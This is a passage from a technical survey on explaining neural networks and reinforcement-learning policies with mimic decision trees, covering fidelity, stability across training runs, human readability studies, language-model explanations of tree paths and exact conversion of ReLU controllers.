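The size of that gap is puzzling. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate's error equals the ordinary linear model's error plus the part of the network's error that a linear function could remove. As shares of the variance in costs, this gives 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11. A linear correction would therefore remove 0.11 of the network's 0.13 error, raising its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A trained network is unlikely to have so much easily removable error, so some of the gap may come from testing the models on data they were not fitted to.

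In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California homes from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in that range but better among the top 10% of incomes, because the network became much less accurate there. Fidelity, measured as the surrogate's R² with the network, was about 0.65 in both groups despite this change.

These experiments don't include trees, and not all of their results apply equally well to trees, but the general argument does apply. In the power-grid study, the tree copied 78.3% of the teacher's top choices and still controlled the grid better than the teacher did, so measuring their agreement wasn't enough to tell which policy was better.

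A linear surrogate can do worse than a linear model trained on the data, but this finding only partly carries over to trees. For a regression tree with fixed splits and averages at its leaves, the errors are related as they are for linear models. With unlimited data, the true averages are the best possible leaf values, so copying a network can't improve on them. But real trees learn from limited data, where a teacher network can help, as it did with Frosst and Hinton's trees. Linear models have less to gain from a teacher because they have few parameters to estimate.

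Trees also avoid some of the limits of a linear surrogate. In a preliminary test, Eshbaugh's network learned the curve *x* sin *x* between −4 and 4, and the linear surrogate had an R² of about zero. A tree that divided this range into 16 equal parts could reach about 0.94. The results for high incomes may not apply to trees either, because constant leaves don't extrapolate as a linear surrogate does.

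Experiments with neural students give mixed evidence on whether closer copies perform better. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often differ from their teachers even when they could match them exactly. These differences could improve a student's accuracy when it had the same design as its teacher, but when the teacher was much larger, closer copies tended to be more accurate. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between student-teacher agreement and student performance in language models, whereas *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong one on small data sets.

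A direct test for trees would measure the mimic's agreement with its teacher, the mimic's accuracy, and the accuracy of a tree of the same size trained on labels, all on the same inputs.

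## Whether repeated training gives the same tree

Two mimic trees can match a network equally well and still explain it differently. This could easily happen with a cart-pole policy described in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). The simulation always started from a similar position, which probably made the cart's position and velocity highly correlated, so the policy could use either one to choose its action. One training run might produce a tree that tests the position and another a tree that tests the velocity, and both trees would choose the same action in nearly every recorded state. Readers of the two trees would disagree about whether the policy depends on the cart's position, and the trees' fidelity scores would be too similar to show who was right.

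Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees* that whether repeated training gives the same tree matters less when the tree replaces the teacher. The path through a replacement tree explains how the prediction was made, even if chance helped determine the tree's structure. But a tree meant to explain the teacher needs to be reproducible, because otherwise its tests may reflect one training run more than the teacher.

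Zhou and colleagues also showed that repeated training can give more consistent tree structures with little change in fidelity. They copied one random forest 100 times into ordinary trees with five layers, drawing new artificial inputs each time. With up to 10,000 inputs per node, the trees had several different structures, but with up to a million, all 100 had the same one. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly changed.

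Stability isn't enough either. A tree with a single leaf that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable and explains nothing.

### Distances between soft trees

In these experiments, the trees differed because their training data differed. Soft trees can differ even when the data stay the same, because gradient descent starts from random weights. Ding and colleagues tested this by training soft and cascading trees five times per setting on the same records. To compare two trees, L and X, they normalised the filters and calculated

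D(L, X) = (1/2N) Σ_n min_m ‖l_m − x_n‖₁ + (1/2M) Σ_m min_n ‖l_m − x_n‖₁

Here l_m and x_n are filters from the two trees, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between their weights. For each filter in one tree, the formula finds the closest filter in the other, and it averages these distances in both directions. (The paper defines M and N as numbers of trees, but a comparison between trees of different shapes only makes sense if they count filters.)

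| Task | Tree | Between runs | To random trees | To the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Soft, depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | Not reported |
| Cart-pole | Cascading, 1+2 | 0.07 | 1.05 | Not reported |
| Cart-pole | Cascading, 2+2 | 0.19 | 1.03 | Not reported |
| Lunar lander | Soft, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lunar lander | Cascading, 2+2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Lunar lander | Cascading, 3+3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

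On cart-pole, trees from different runs were much closer to each other than to random trees. On lunar lander, the distance between soft trees from different runs was more than half their distance to a random tree. The paper's caption describes the cascading trees as generally more stable, but they were more stable only on cart-pole.

The last column is the most worrying. Ding and colleagues had rewritten the lunar-lander teacher as a tree, so they knew which tests it used. The soft trees' filters were only slightly closer to those tests than to random ones, and the larger cascade's filters were slightly closer to the random ones. The mimics resembled each other more than they resembled the teacher.

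### Differences in feature importance

Ding and colleagues also compared how much each tree relied on each feature. For a single input, they calculated importance in three ways:

1. Add up the filters along the path to the most probable leaf.
2. Add up the same filters, but first multiply each one by the probability of the branch taken, so that nodes with nearly even splits count for less.
3. Take the gradient of the tree's output with respect to the input, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes.

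Averaging the results over the states in an episode gives a global importance for each feature.

Ding and colleagues applied all three methods to the three depth-5 lunar-lander trees from their appendix, whose agreement with the teacher was 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79%. If all three trees were tested on the same states, any two of them must have chosen the same action in at least 93.6% of those states. They calculated the importances on the states from one of the teacher's episodes, so that differences in how the trees played couldn't affect the comparison. The importances still differed considerably between trees with every method. The paper shows the differences in plots but doesn't quantify them.

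The paper may have mixed up the labels of its methods. It attributes the similar results of the second and third methods to most branch probabilities on the path being close to 1, but multiplying filters by numbers close to 1 would make the second method resemble the first, not the third.

Ding and colleagues concluded that imitation with trees is not suitable for interpreting the original agent, because of this instability and the accuracy that trees lose when discretised. In the paper's closing section, they write more cautiously that the approach "may not be proper".

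### One tree, many sets of weights

Some of the measured instability may come from different ways of writing the same tree. Reversing the signs of a node's weights and bias swaps its two branch probabilities. If the node's two subtrees also swap places, every input still reaches each leaf with the same probability. Kanoh and Sugiyama (2024), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Differentiable Tree Ensembles*, call this "subtree flip invariance". Each inner node can be flipped independently, so a depth-3 tree, with seven inner nodes, has at least 2^7 = 128 equivalent parameter settings. A depth-4 tree, with 15 inner nodes, has at least 32,768.

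Ding and colleagues' distance matches filters wherever they are in the tree, so swapping subtrees doesn't affect it, but reversing the signs does. For example, a filter of (0.75, 0.25) in one tree and a filter of (−0.75, −0.25) in another can represent exactly the same split, yet the distance between them is 2, the largest possible when absolute weights add up to 1. The measure can therefore overstate instability. It is unclear how much it did so here, because a version that ignored signs would also reduce the distances to random trees and to the teacher.

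The measure can understate instability too. It ignores the leaves and the order of the tests, so two trees with the same filters in different places have a distance of zero even if their predictions differ. It also gives a filter at the root the same weight as one just above the leaves.

The first two ways of calculating importance have the same problem with signs. In the worked cart-pole tree, the path to the far-right leaf passes through filters of (3, 1) and (10, 0), which add up to (13, 1). Flipping the root changes its filter to (−3, −1) and the total to (7, −1). This nearly halves the angle's importance and changes the sign of the velocity's, although the tree still computes the same function. Reversing a filter's sign whenever the path takes the left branch would fix this, giving (13, 1) for both versions.

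The gradient doesn't need such a correction because it depends only on the function the tree computes. For the input (0.1, 0.2), the gradient of the average probability of "push right" is about (1.06, 0.21) both before and after the flip. Since gradient-based importance also varied between Ding and colleagues' trees, flips can't explain all the instability.

The gradients could still have differed because some trees had sharper branches, which make a tree's output steep near the boundaries between actions and almost flat elsewhere. This would be fairly harmless, since two trees can choose the same actions even if one has sharper branches. Comparing only the relative importance of the features would remove differences in overall steepness.

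Kanoh and Sugiyama provide evidence that flips matter in practice. They trained ensembles of soft trees from different random starts and blended the weights of two ensembles. Pairing up similar trees before blending wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Blending preserved almost all of the accuracy when they also searched for the best flips and, for trees that use one test per level, the best order of tests. However, an ensemble has many trees to pair up, so two single mimic trees might still differ after the best flips.

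### How far the conclusion reaches

Ding and colleagues' evidence comes from two small tasks and five runs per kind of tree, and they compared feature importance in only three trees, using one episode. Five runs can reveal a large difference but can't establish that a result is reliable. Even if a feature was the most important in all five, it might be the most important in as few as 55% of all runs, at the 95% confidence level.

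Results for hand-written teachers may also not carry over to neural networks. A network could be easier to copy consistently, because its action probabilities restrict the tree more than a record of chosen actions does. It could also be harder, because a network needn't contain anything like a tree's tests. The lunar-lander teacher did contain such tests, and the mimics still didn't recover them, perhaps partly because the depth-4 soft trees were imperfect copies. Reversed signs could also have added to the distance.

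The cart-pole results count against rejecting tree imitation in general. The distance between runs was 0.07, compared with 1.05 to random trees, which suggests that training found nearly the same filters each time. The experiments do give good reason to distrust an explanation based on a single soft tree, especially on lunar lander. But Ding and colleagues don't report whether any findings, such as which feature mattered most, held across all their runs. A finding that did could still be informative about the teacher.

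### Generating more inputs

With ordinary trees, researchers can reduce the variation between runs by querying the teacher on more inputs. This works because a greedy algorithm has no random starting weights, so its trees vary mainly because the sampled inputs vary.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani's algorithm, which predates VIPER, works as follows:

1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs.
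2. At each leaf, draw new inputs from this mixture that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the leaf.
3. Label these inputs with the teacher and find the best single-feature split.
4. Replace the leaf that offers the largest improvement with its best split, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

There is a proof that, with enough inputs, the tree's predictions almost always match those of the greedy tree that unlimited data would produce. It assumes that the inputs have a continuous, bounded distribution over a limited range and that no two splits tie for best.

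One study measured stability by extracting ten trees from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. It compared each pair of trees node by node, counting two nodes as equal if they were in the same position and had the same feature and threshold. On average, 52% of nodes were equal with 2,000 inputs per node and 67% with 20,000. The figures were 22% and 25% for an older method that doesn't direct its sampling at individual nodes.

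A third of the nodes still differed after a tenfold increase in data, but this measure is strict. Thresholds of 0.500 and 0.501 count as different, and two trees that use the same tests in a different order may have no equal nodes. The measure would be useless for soft trees, because their trained weights almost never match exactly.

Zhou and colleagues instead let the data determine the sample size. At each node, they estimate the probability *p* that a new sample would favour a rival split over the current best one. If *p* is above the chosen tolerance α, they increase the sample from *n* to about

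n′ = n(Z_α/Z_p)²

where Z_α and Z_p are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and *p*. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a *p* of 0.3, the node needs about six times as many inputs. When two splits are almost equally good, the required sample becomes enormous, so the method needs an upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 patients. With up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. Many published mimic trees use far smaller samples, and they warn that the resulting explanations may depend more on the sample than on the teacher.

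### A theorem about split stability

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, proved that a split settles on a fixed value as the number of artificial inputs grows. They make three assumptions: there is a single best split, the inputs are a uniform random sample, and the algorithm finds the split by greedy search. Under these conditions, they conclude that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For a feature that ranges from *a* to *b*, their approximate 95% confidence interval for the best threshold is

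estimated threshold ± 3(b − a)/(2(n − 1))

If the pole's angle ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 radians, about 1,000 inputs would determine the threshold to within 0.0006 radians.

That is probably too optimistic for most teachers. The proof averages the teacher's output over all the other features, which makes the output an exact function of the feature being split. In a real sample, the other features still vary and add noise. Lu and Lee checked the interval on a step function, where it contained the true threshold about 95% of the time for samples of 500 or more. If the output rises smoothly instead of jumping, neighbouring thresholds are almost equally good, so they are harder to tell apart.

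A small error near the root can also grow further down the tree, because it changes which inputs reach every lower node. Lu and Lee therefore fit each split about 100 times on new inputs and keep the most common result before moving on to the next. They also use these fits to measure stability by how often each feature is chosen and how much its threshold varies when it is. In a simulation with nine splits, eight used the same feature every time and the ninth did so 97% of the time.

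The theorem doesn't cover soft trees trained by gradient descent. Their nodes weigh many features, training adjusts all the nodes together, and different starting weights can lead to different solutions. More data won't necessarily remove those differences. The theorem also doesn't cover GradTree's single-feature trees, because they don't use greedy search. The heat-pump trees that grow one node at a time are closer to the trees it covers, but each of their nodes is still a soft, weighted split during training.

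Lu and Lee say uniform sampling works well with fewer than about 20 continuous features and becomes inefficient beyond that. It can also produce stable splits where there are no real data. When they copied a support vector machine that predicted Boston house prices, two branches of the tree contained none of the observed houses.

### What to report across seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including a soft tree's starting weights. Anyone who uses a mimic tree as an explanation should train it with many seeds and report the fidelity of every tree, not just the best one. It also helps to report how often the trees agree, because two trees that each match the teacher on 95% of inputs may disagree with each other on up to 10%.

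Comparisons of filters should allow for flips and include random trees as a baseline. Trying every combination of flips soon becomes impractical as trees get deeper, since a depth-5 tree already has about two billion combinations. A quicker method works up from the bottom. It finds the best match for each pair of nodes at the same level, with and without a flip, reusing the matches already found for their subtrees. Two depth-5 trees have only 341 such pairs.

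For feature importance, the most useful figures are each feature's average and spread across seeds, computed on the same inputs with a method unaffected by flips. For trees with single-feature tests, a user can report how often each feature appears at the root and how much its threshold varies. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) groups candidate rule lists by structure, and counting the members of each group would show whether one structure dominates.

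The user should then state how many runs support each claim about the teacher. "The root tested the pole's angle in 19 of 20 runs" is much more informative than a picture of one tree. Twenty runs give stronger evidence than five. If a finding appears in all 20, it probably holds in at least 86% of runs.

The seed, the sampled inputs and the teacher are best varied separately, because varying each one tests something different. Zhou and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and left open whether a forest trained on another sample of patients would lead to a different tree. The teacher should stay fixed if the tree is meant to explain one particular network, but it has to vary as well if the aim is to learn about the task. On the Boston data, air pollution was among the three most important variables in Lu and Lee's tree for a random forest, but the crime rate took its place in the tree for the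 support vector machine.

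## What people can read from a mimic tree

When a soft tree predicts from its most probable leaf, the explanation of an output consists of the filters on the path to that leaf, the branch taken at each, and the leaf's distribution. Another training run may produce different filters, so reading one tree correctly is not enough to understand the network it copies.

### Filters as pictures

Frosst and Hinton drew a depth-4 tree for handwritten digits. They displayed each node's 784 weights as a small image and labelled the branches with the digits still likely. At the rightmost inner node, only 3 and 8 remain. An 8 is closed on the left where a 3 has two gaps, and that node's weights respond to ink in those gaps.

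Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the gaps cover 20 pixels, each with a weight of 0.3, and that the bias is −3. An 8 that fills both gaps scores 20 × 0.3 − 3 = 3, which gives the branch for 8 a probability of 0.95. A 3 that leaves them empty scores −3, which gives that branch a probability of 0.05. If a sloppily written digit fills half of the pixels, the score is 0 and each branch gets a probability of 0.5.

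People need the labels on the branches to read the filter this way, because the labels show that it only has to separate two digits. A 0 also has ink on the left, so the filter might send it towards 8, but nodes higher up should already have sent it elsewhere.

For Connect4, Frosst and Hinton read the root filter as separating games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They inferred that the two kinds of game develop differently enough to be worth splitting at the start. This conclusion is about Connect4, not about the network that helped train the tree, and they based it on the picture of the filter without testing it separately on the games.

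### The size of an explanation

The eight filters on one path of the depth-8 digit tree contain 6,272 weights. A person can take them in as eight pictures, because every weight applies to the brightness of a pixel and neighbouring pixels form strokes. But the tree Frosst and Hinton show has only 15 filters, while the depth-8 tree, whose accuracy they report, has 255.

Marton also had to shrink soft trees before drawing them, from a size of 7 in the experiments to 4 in the figures, but he could draw all 59 nodes of a tree with hard, single-feature tests.

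Tables of measurements usually have fewer features than images, but filters learned from them can be harder to read. In Yang's depth-3 trees for wines, a path has only 39 weights, but they apply to 13 different measurements that can't be arranged into a recognisable picture. Without a penalty, the largest weight at a node made up 18% of the total on average, only three percentage points more than the next largest, so a reader couldn't ignore any of the others. Frosst and Hinton say they focused on spatial data for the sake of visualisation, and they show no filters for their Letter data.

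Yang's penalty raised the largest weight's average share to 78% on the wines and 70% on the digit images. The digit nodes differed widely. A node whose largest share is 70% can effectively use no more than about two pixels, but the average was nine, so some nodes must still have used many. Concentrating the weights may also help less with images than with tables, since a reader learns less from a single pixel than from a visible stroke.

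The penalty worked well in two small control tasks, where Yang trained the trees on reward without a teacher. In a simplified Pac-Man game with 14 inputs, the number of inputs that made up 90% of a node's weight fell from 10 to about 3, and the tree still cleared the map in every test episode. Yang ran each task with only two seeds and did not test whether people understood the trees better.

Policies require more reading because each path explains only one action. A 500-step cart-pole episode has 500 paths, even if many are identical. To make tree policies easier to follow over time, *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) proposes action chunking, in which a policy chooses a sequence of actions at once.

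### Following a tree by hand

Silva and colleagues tested readability in an online survey with 15 participants. Each participant received a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for the cart-pole task. For each model, participants worked out by hand what the policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the model was.

Participants rated both the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and completed the tasks significantly faster with them. The test statistic for time was 26, and the maximum with 15 people and three policies is 30, so nearly everyone's times must have put the three policies in a similar order.

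Participants saw a discretised tree and rule list, with no soft splits or filters, so the study doesn't show that people understand soft trees. Both models were trained by reinforcement learning and didn't copy a teacher. The researchers also simplified the network by giving it binary weights and removing its activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), which favoured the network by making its arithmetic easier. Participants who saw the full network afterwards consistently said they would have given up.

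Participants traced a decision through a policy they could see in full. They didn't have to predict what a black box would do, notice where a tree differed from its teacher, or correct a mistake. The analysis covers ratings and times, but not how often the answers were right. Calculating a network's output by hand is also a weak baseline for the tree, since nobody would normally try to understand a network that way. Watching recordings of the policy would be a more realistic comparison.

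In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran a larger study with a tree that did copy a neural policy. Fifty participants saw states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured accuracy and response time, and after four trials asked participants how much they trusted the tree. They conclude that the method preserves comprehensibility and trust.

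The tree's inputs, however, were 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen. In one example, feature 13 is 6.81, above its threshold of 0.81, so the path goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the path goes left twice and ends at action 7. A reader can follow this path by comparing numbers, without learning whether the policy is avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet. Accuracy in the study means agreement with the tree's output, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a participant understood the game or the network.

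Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and propose giving them one in future work. The study also tested only one kind of readable policy, so it can't show whether another kind would have been easier to follow.

### Features with a visible meaning

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with a framework called Represent And Mimic. It prepares the tree's inputs so that people can see what they stand for:

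1. A neural network divides each screen image into objects, such as the bird and the pillars in Flappy Bird, and describes each object with a few numbers.
2. To show what a number means, a decoder redraws the image while the number moves from its lowest to its highest value. In one case, the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar changes.
3. A search algorithm builds an ordinary tree from these numbers to predict the teacher's advantages. It tries many sequences of splits and scores each tree by its size and its errors.

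On Flappy Bird, a CART tree needed 1,007 leaves when it used the raw image and 204 when it used the learned features. A tree that used both the learned features and the search needed 62. All three fitted the teacher's advantages about equally well.

Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities without telling them which method was new. After watching the redrawn images, all 12 correctly described what the learned features meant. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influence the output. Seven practitioners could describe what such a map captured, and four could do so for a tree that used the raw image. Ten preferred the tree with learned features, and two preferred the saliency map because they found it more straightforward.

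This is better evidence of understanding than tracing a path, because the participants had to say what the features represented. But the tree they preferred was also about a sixteenth the size of the other, so their preference can't be attributed to its features alone. The participants were experts, and they weren't asked to predict the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues also warn that learned features may not have a clear meaning in every game. To rely on the tree's explanation, a reader has to trust that a second neural network describes the screen correctly.

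The decoder also lets people ask "what if" questions. To test how much the bird's distance from the pillar matters, Liu and colleagues set that feature to 0 in all the examples, redrew the images and ran the teacher on them. They then removed the tree's splits on that feature and recalculated its predictions. In one example, the predicted advantage of moving down fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This test uses the teacher's response to a changed image, so it shows more about the teacher than the original tree alone does.

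### A tree for part of a network

A tree can also copy only the last layers of a network. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) does this for VGG16, an image classifier, using images of 16 types of object and animal. The network turns each image into 8,192 internal features, and a tree is trained to do the rest of the classification. Each node tests a weighted sum of the features, but a penalty during training sets most of the weights to zero. The splits are hard, so the tree needs no later conversion.

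| Model | Total nodes | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| More accurate tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Tree with one leaf per class | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |

The smallest tree arranges the classes in a hierarchy. Hada and colleagues thought the groups reflected the backgrounds of the photographs. For instance, ships are near killer whales and coral reefs, while land animals form their own group. If this is right, the network might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road.

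Readers can easily read too much into such a hierarchy. Hada and colleagues describe one group as man-made objects often found on roads, but it includes airliners and warplanes. They place the bald eagle in a group found "on the sea or on the air". With descriptions this flexible, a reader could find a theme in many arrangements. However, the hierarchy stayed the same over a wide range of penalty strengths, so it is less likely to be an accident of one setting. Researchers could test the explanation directly with photographs of eagles on roads.

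Hada and colleagues tested what the tree implied about the network's internal features by changing those features in the original network. The features are never negative, and the nodes' biases are almost zero, so changing the features can force a node's decision. Suppose a node has weights of 2 and −1 and the features are 1 and 3. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the input goes left. Setting the second feature to zero raises the score to 2, so the input goes right. If all the features with negative weights are zero, the score can't be negative, so every input goes right. Adding small positive values to the features with positive weights makes the effect more robust.

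Combining these changes along a path should send every image to the chosen leaf. When the researchers made the same changes inside VGG16, the network assigned nearly all the test images to the chosen class. Around 200 of the 8,192 features were critical for each change. More selective edits were less reliable. Edits that turned one class into another also changed a few images from other classes, and edits meant to stop the network from predicting a class failed for some images.

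Hada and colleagues also kept only the 1,366 features that the more accurate tree used, and the network's predictions hardly changed. Ordinary mimic trees can match a network's outputs while using different information, but these edits show that the tree's features also affect the network. It is still unclear what these features detect in an image, so the tree shows how the network gets from its internal features to a class, but not how it computes those features from pixels.

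### Cutting a policy tree down

A simpler way to make a tree readable is to remove parts of it. The main method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* works on ordinary trees that copy neural policies:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
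4. Keep the change if the return stays above a limit. Otherwise, divide the batch in half and try each part separately.
5. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

For cart-pole, one step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its performance. On the continuous version of lunar lander, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and an average return of 236.5. With 120 leaves the return fell to 154.6, but with 32 it was 206.4, just above the landing threshold of 200. The returns of these three trees varied by ±91 to ±146, so the apparent recovery could partly be chance.

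Pruning by return suits a tree that will replace its teacher, but it can remove important branches from a tree meant to explain the teacher. For example, a policy may rarely visit a dangerous state, so its unusual action there may hardly change the average return, but that action could be what an inspector wants to know about. Measuring the tree's agreement with the teacher after each cut, especially in rare states, would reveal such losses.

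The study uses the number of leaves as its measure of interpretability and doesn't test the trees on people. It acknowledges that a larger tree with meaningful features could be easier to understand than a smaller one. The Ms. Pac-Man example supports this, since a path of three tests on unnamed features explains very little.

### Putting a path into words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a path through a tree into an explanation. The researchers used DAgger to copy a policy into an ordinary tree. For each action they wanted to explain, they gave the language model the path, a description of the task and some example explanations.

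One of their tasks was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room first, while others cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them. The teachers were hand-written policies, so the researchers knew each agent's real strategy and goal. A human expert checked explanations by GPT-4 for agents that explored first, with 20 cases for each figure:

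| Information given to GPT-4 | Correct strategy, distant goal | Correct goal, distant goal | Correct strategy, ambiguous state | Correct goal, ambiguous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 90% | 25% | 90% | 35% |
| Examples of states and actions | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| No record of behaviour | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

In the ambiguous states, both strategies lead to the same current action but different next actions. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent's goal was to rescue victims. The path corrected this because most of its tests checked whether rooms had been explored, but GPT-4 still usually identified the wrong specific goal.

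Zhang and colleagues also checked the explanations for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as facts. Explanations based on paths contained far fewer than the alternatives. Giving GPT-4 examples of states and actions sometimes produced more hallucinations than giving it no record of behaviour, probably because its answers were more cautious when it had less information.

In one study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. This tests understanding better than tracing a tree does, because participants had to apply the explanation to a new decision. When a language model wrote the explanation from a path, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation. If people were right half the time without help, this would raise their accuracy to 80%. The odds were also 18 times as high as when the same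 path was written out in a fixed template, so the language model's wording seems to have helped a great deal. Predictions were not significantly different with explanations by a human expert, although a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

The statements that participants marked as false had no significant relation to the actual hallucinations in the explanations. Participants also showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over those based on examples of states and actions, although the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation even though they knew it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

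Developers therefore can't rely on users to catch invented reasons. A program could check whether every feature mentioned in an explanation appears on the path, but this wouldn't verify the purpose the language model gives for the action. For example, a path may test whether rooms have been explored, but "the engineer wants to explore" is an inference. Zhang and colleagues could check such claims because they had written the agents' strategies. A neural policy usually has no written strategy to check against, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the explanation matches how the policy decides.

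## Exact conversion, verification and trees trained without a teacher

The main objection to explaining a network with a mimic tree is that the tree describes the network wrongly wherever the two disagree, and even where they agree, the network may have reached its answer in a different way. The same objection applies to other surrogates.

The best-known version of the argument is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, nobody knows which cases those are. Her example of a misleading copy is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in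 it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objected that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She recommended building readable models from the start.

### What agreement can support

One reply is that many questions about a network concern only what it does. For example, whether a policy pushes right whenever the pole leans and swings to the right doesn't depend on the arithmetic the network uses. If the tree and the network agree in those states, the tree is good enough evidence for a claim about that behavior. The same applies to claims about which applicants a network rejects or what kinds of mistakes it makes. Agreement doesn't support claims about the network's intermediate steps, such as whether it checks the angle before the swing.

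A rule from a small leaf also needs its own fidelity score, because a tree can match its network well overall and still disagree with it at that leaf. Suppose the tree matches the network on 95% of inputs. If a leaf receives 30% of the inputs, the network must agree with it on at least 25 of every 30, or 83%, even if all the disagreements fall there, but if a leaf receives only 4%, the network could disagree with it every time.

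Whether a network uses a certain feature is partly a question about its behaviour. For example, anyone who can query a cart-pole policy can test whether it uses the cart's position by changing the position, keeping the other three inputs fixed, and checking whether the push changes. Recorded data can't settle the question if position and velocity always change together in it.

### Converting a network exactly

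The tree and the network would never disagree if they were equivalent. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) showed how to build an equivalent tree for controllers that choose from a fixed set of actions and use ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). Once we know which units are on, every output of the network is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

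The algorithm builds the tree from the root, applying these rules at each node:

1. Look for a unit that is on for some of the inputs that can reach the node and off for others. If there is one, split the inputs on whether it is on.
2. If there isn't, check whether different inputs at the node can still lead to different actions. If so, split on the difference between two of the outputs.
3. If only one action is possible, make the node a leaf.

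Chang and colleagues give an example with one hidden unit, which outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's three outputs are 0.001, 0 and the unit's value, and it picks the action with the largest output. When *x* is zero or less, the unit outputs 0, so the network picks action 1. When *x* is positive, the network still picks action 1 up to 0.001 and picks action 3 above that. The resulting tree tests whether *x* is above 0 and then whether it is above 0.001.

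Two of the three leaves choose action 1, so a single test at 0.001 would have been enough. The tree has an extra test because it reproduces the network's units as well as its outputs. This partly answers the objection that a copy works differently from the original, but it doesn't make the tree easy to understand. Each test still uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and Frosst and Hinton turned to trees because individual units make little sense in isolation.

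Chang and colleagues call the resulting trees soft decision trees, but the trees behave like hard ones because each node sends the whole input down its more likely branch and each leaf stores one action.

### Why exact trees grow so large

A network with *n* hidden units has 2^n possible on-off patterns. One of the mountain-car networks has two hidden layers of 32 units each, so it has 2^64 patterns, or about 18 quintillion. A tree that split on every unit along every path would be impossible to store.

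Most of those patterns never occur. The mountain-car controller has only two inputs, position and velocity, so each unit in the first layer divides a flat plane along a straight line. Thirty-two lines can cut a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions. Within each region, the second layer can make at most another 529. Chang and colleagues' bound also multiplies by 2 to the power of the number of actions, which gives

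529 × 529 × 2³ ≈ 2.2 million nodes

The algorithm avoids the impossible branches by solving a small linear program before each split, to check that some input could go each way.

Chang and colleagues say the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the network. This is correct if the other dimensions stay fixed, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. Doubling the width of the mountain-car network multiplies the bound by about 16. For a network that takes images with hundreds of pixels as input, the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

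The actual trees were smaller than a full expansion, and the percentage saved rose with the number of layers. The paper plots the numbers of leaves but gives only one in the text, three leaves for a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit. Every controller took less than a minute to convert. The cart-pole trees grew faster than the mountain-car trees, which the paper attributes to cart-pole's four inputs.

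Exact trees like these are mainly suited to use by a computer. Vos and Verwer (2024) make the same point in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* about dtControl, an earlier tool that converts controllers exactly but usually produces trees too large to interpret. Chang and colleagues kept the network for running the controller and used the tree only to prove things about it, so Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the original unnecessary doesn't quite hold.

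### When the network has learned a small tree

Exact conversion can produce a large tree even if the network has learned a simple rule. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studied when the simple rule can be recovered efficiently. The theory covers networks whose outputs match a small decision tree over yes-or-no inputs. Finding such a tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Boix-Adserà's algorithm also uses the activations of the network's internal units.

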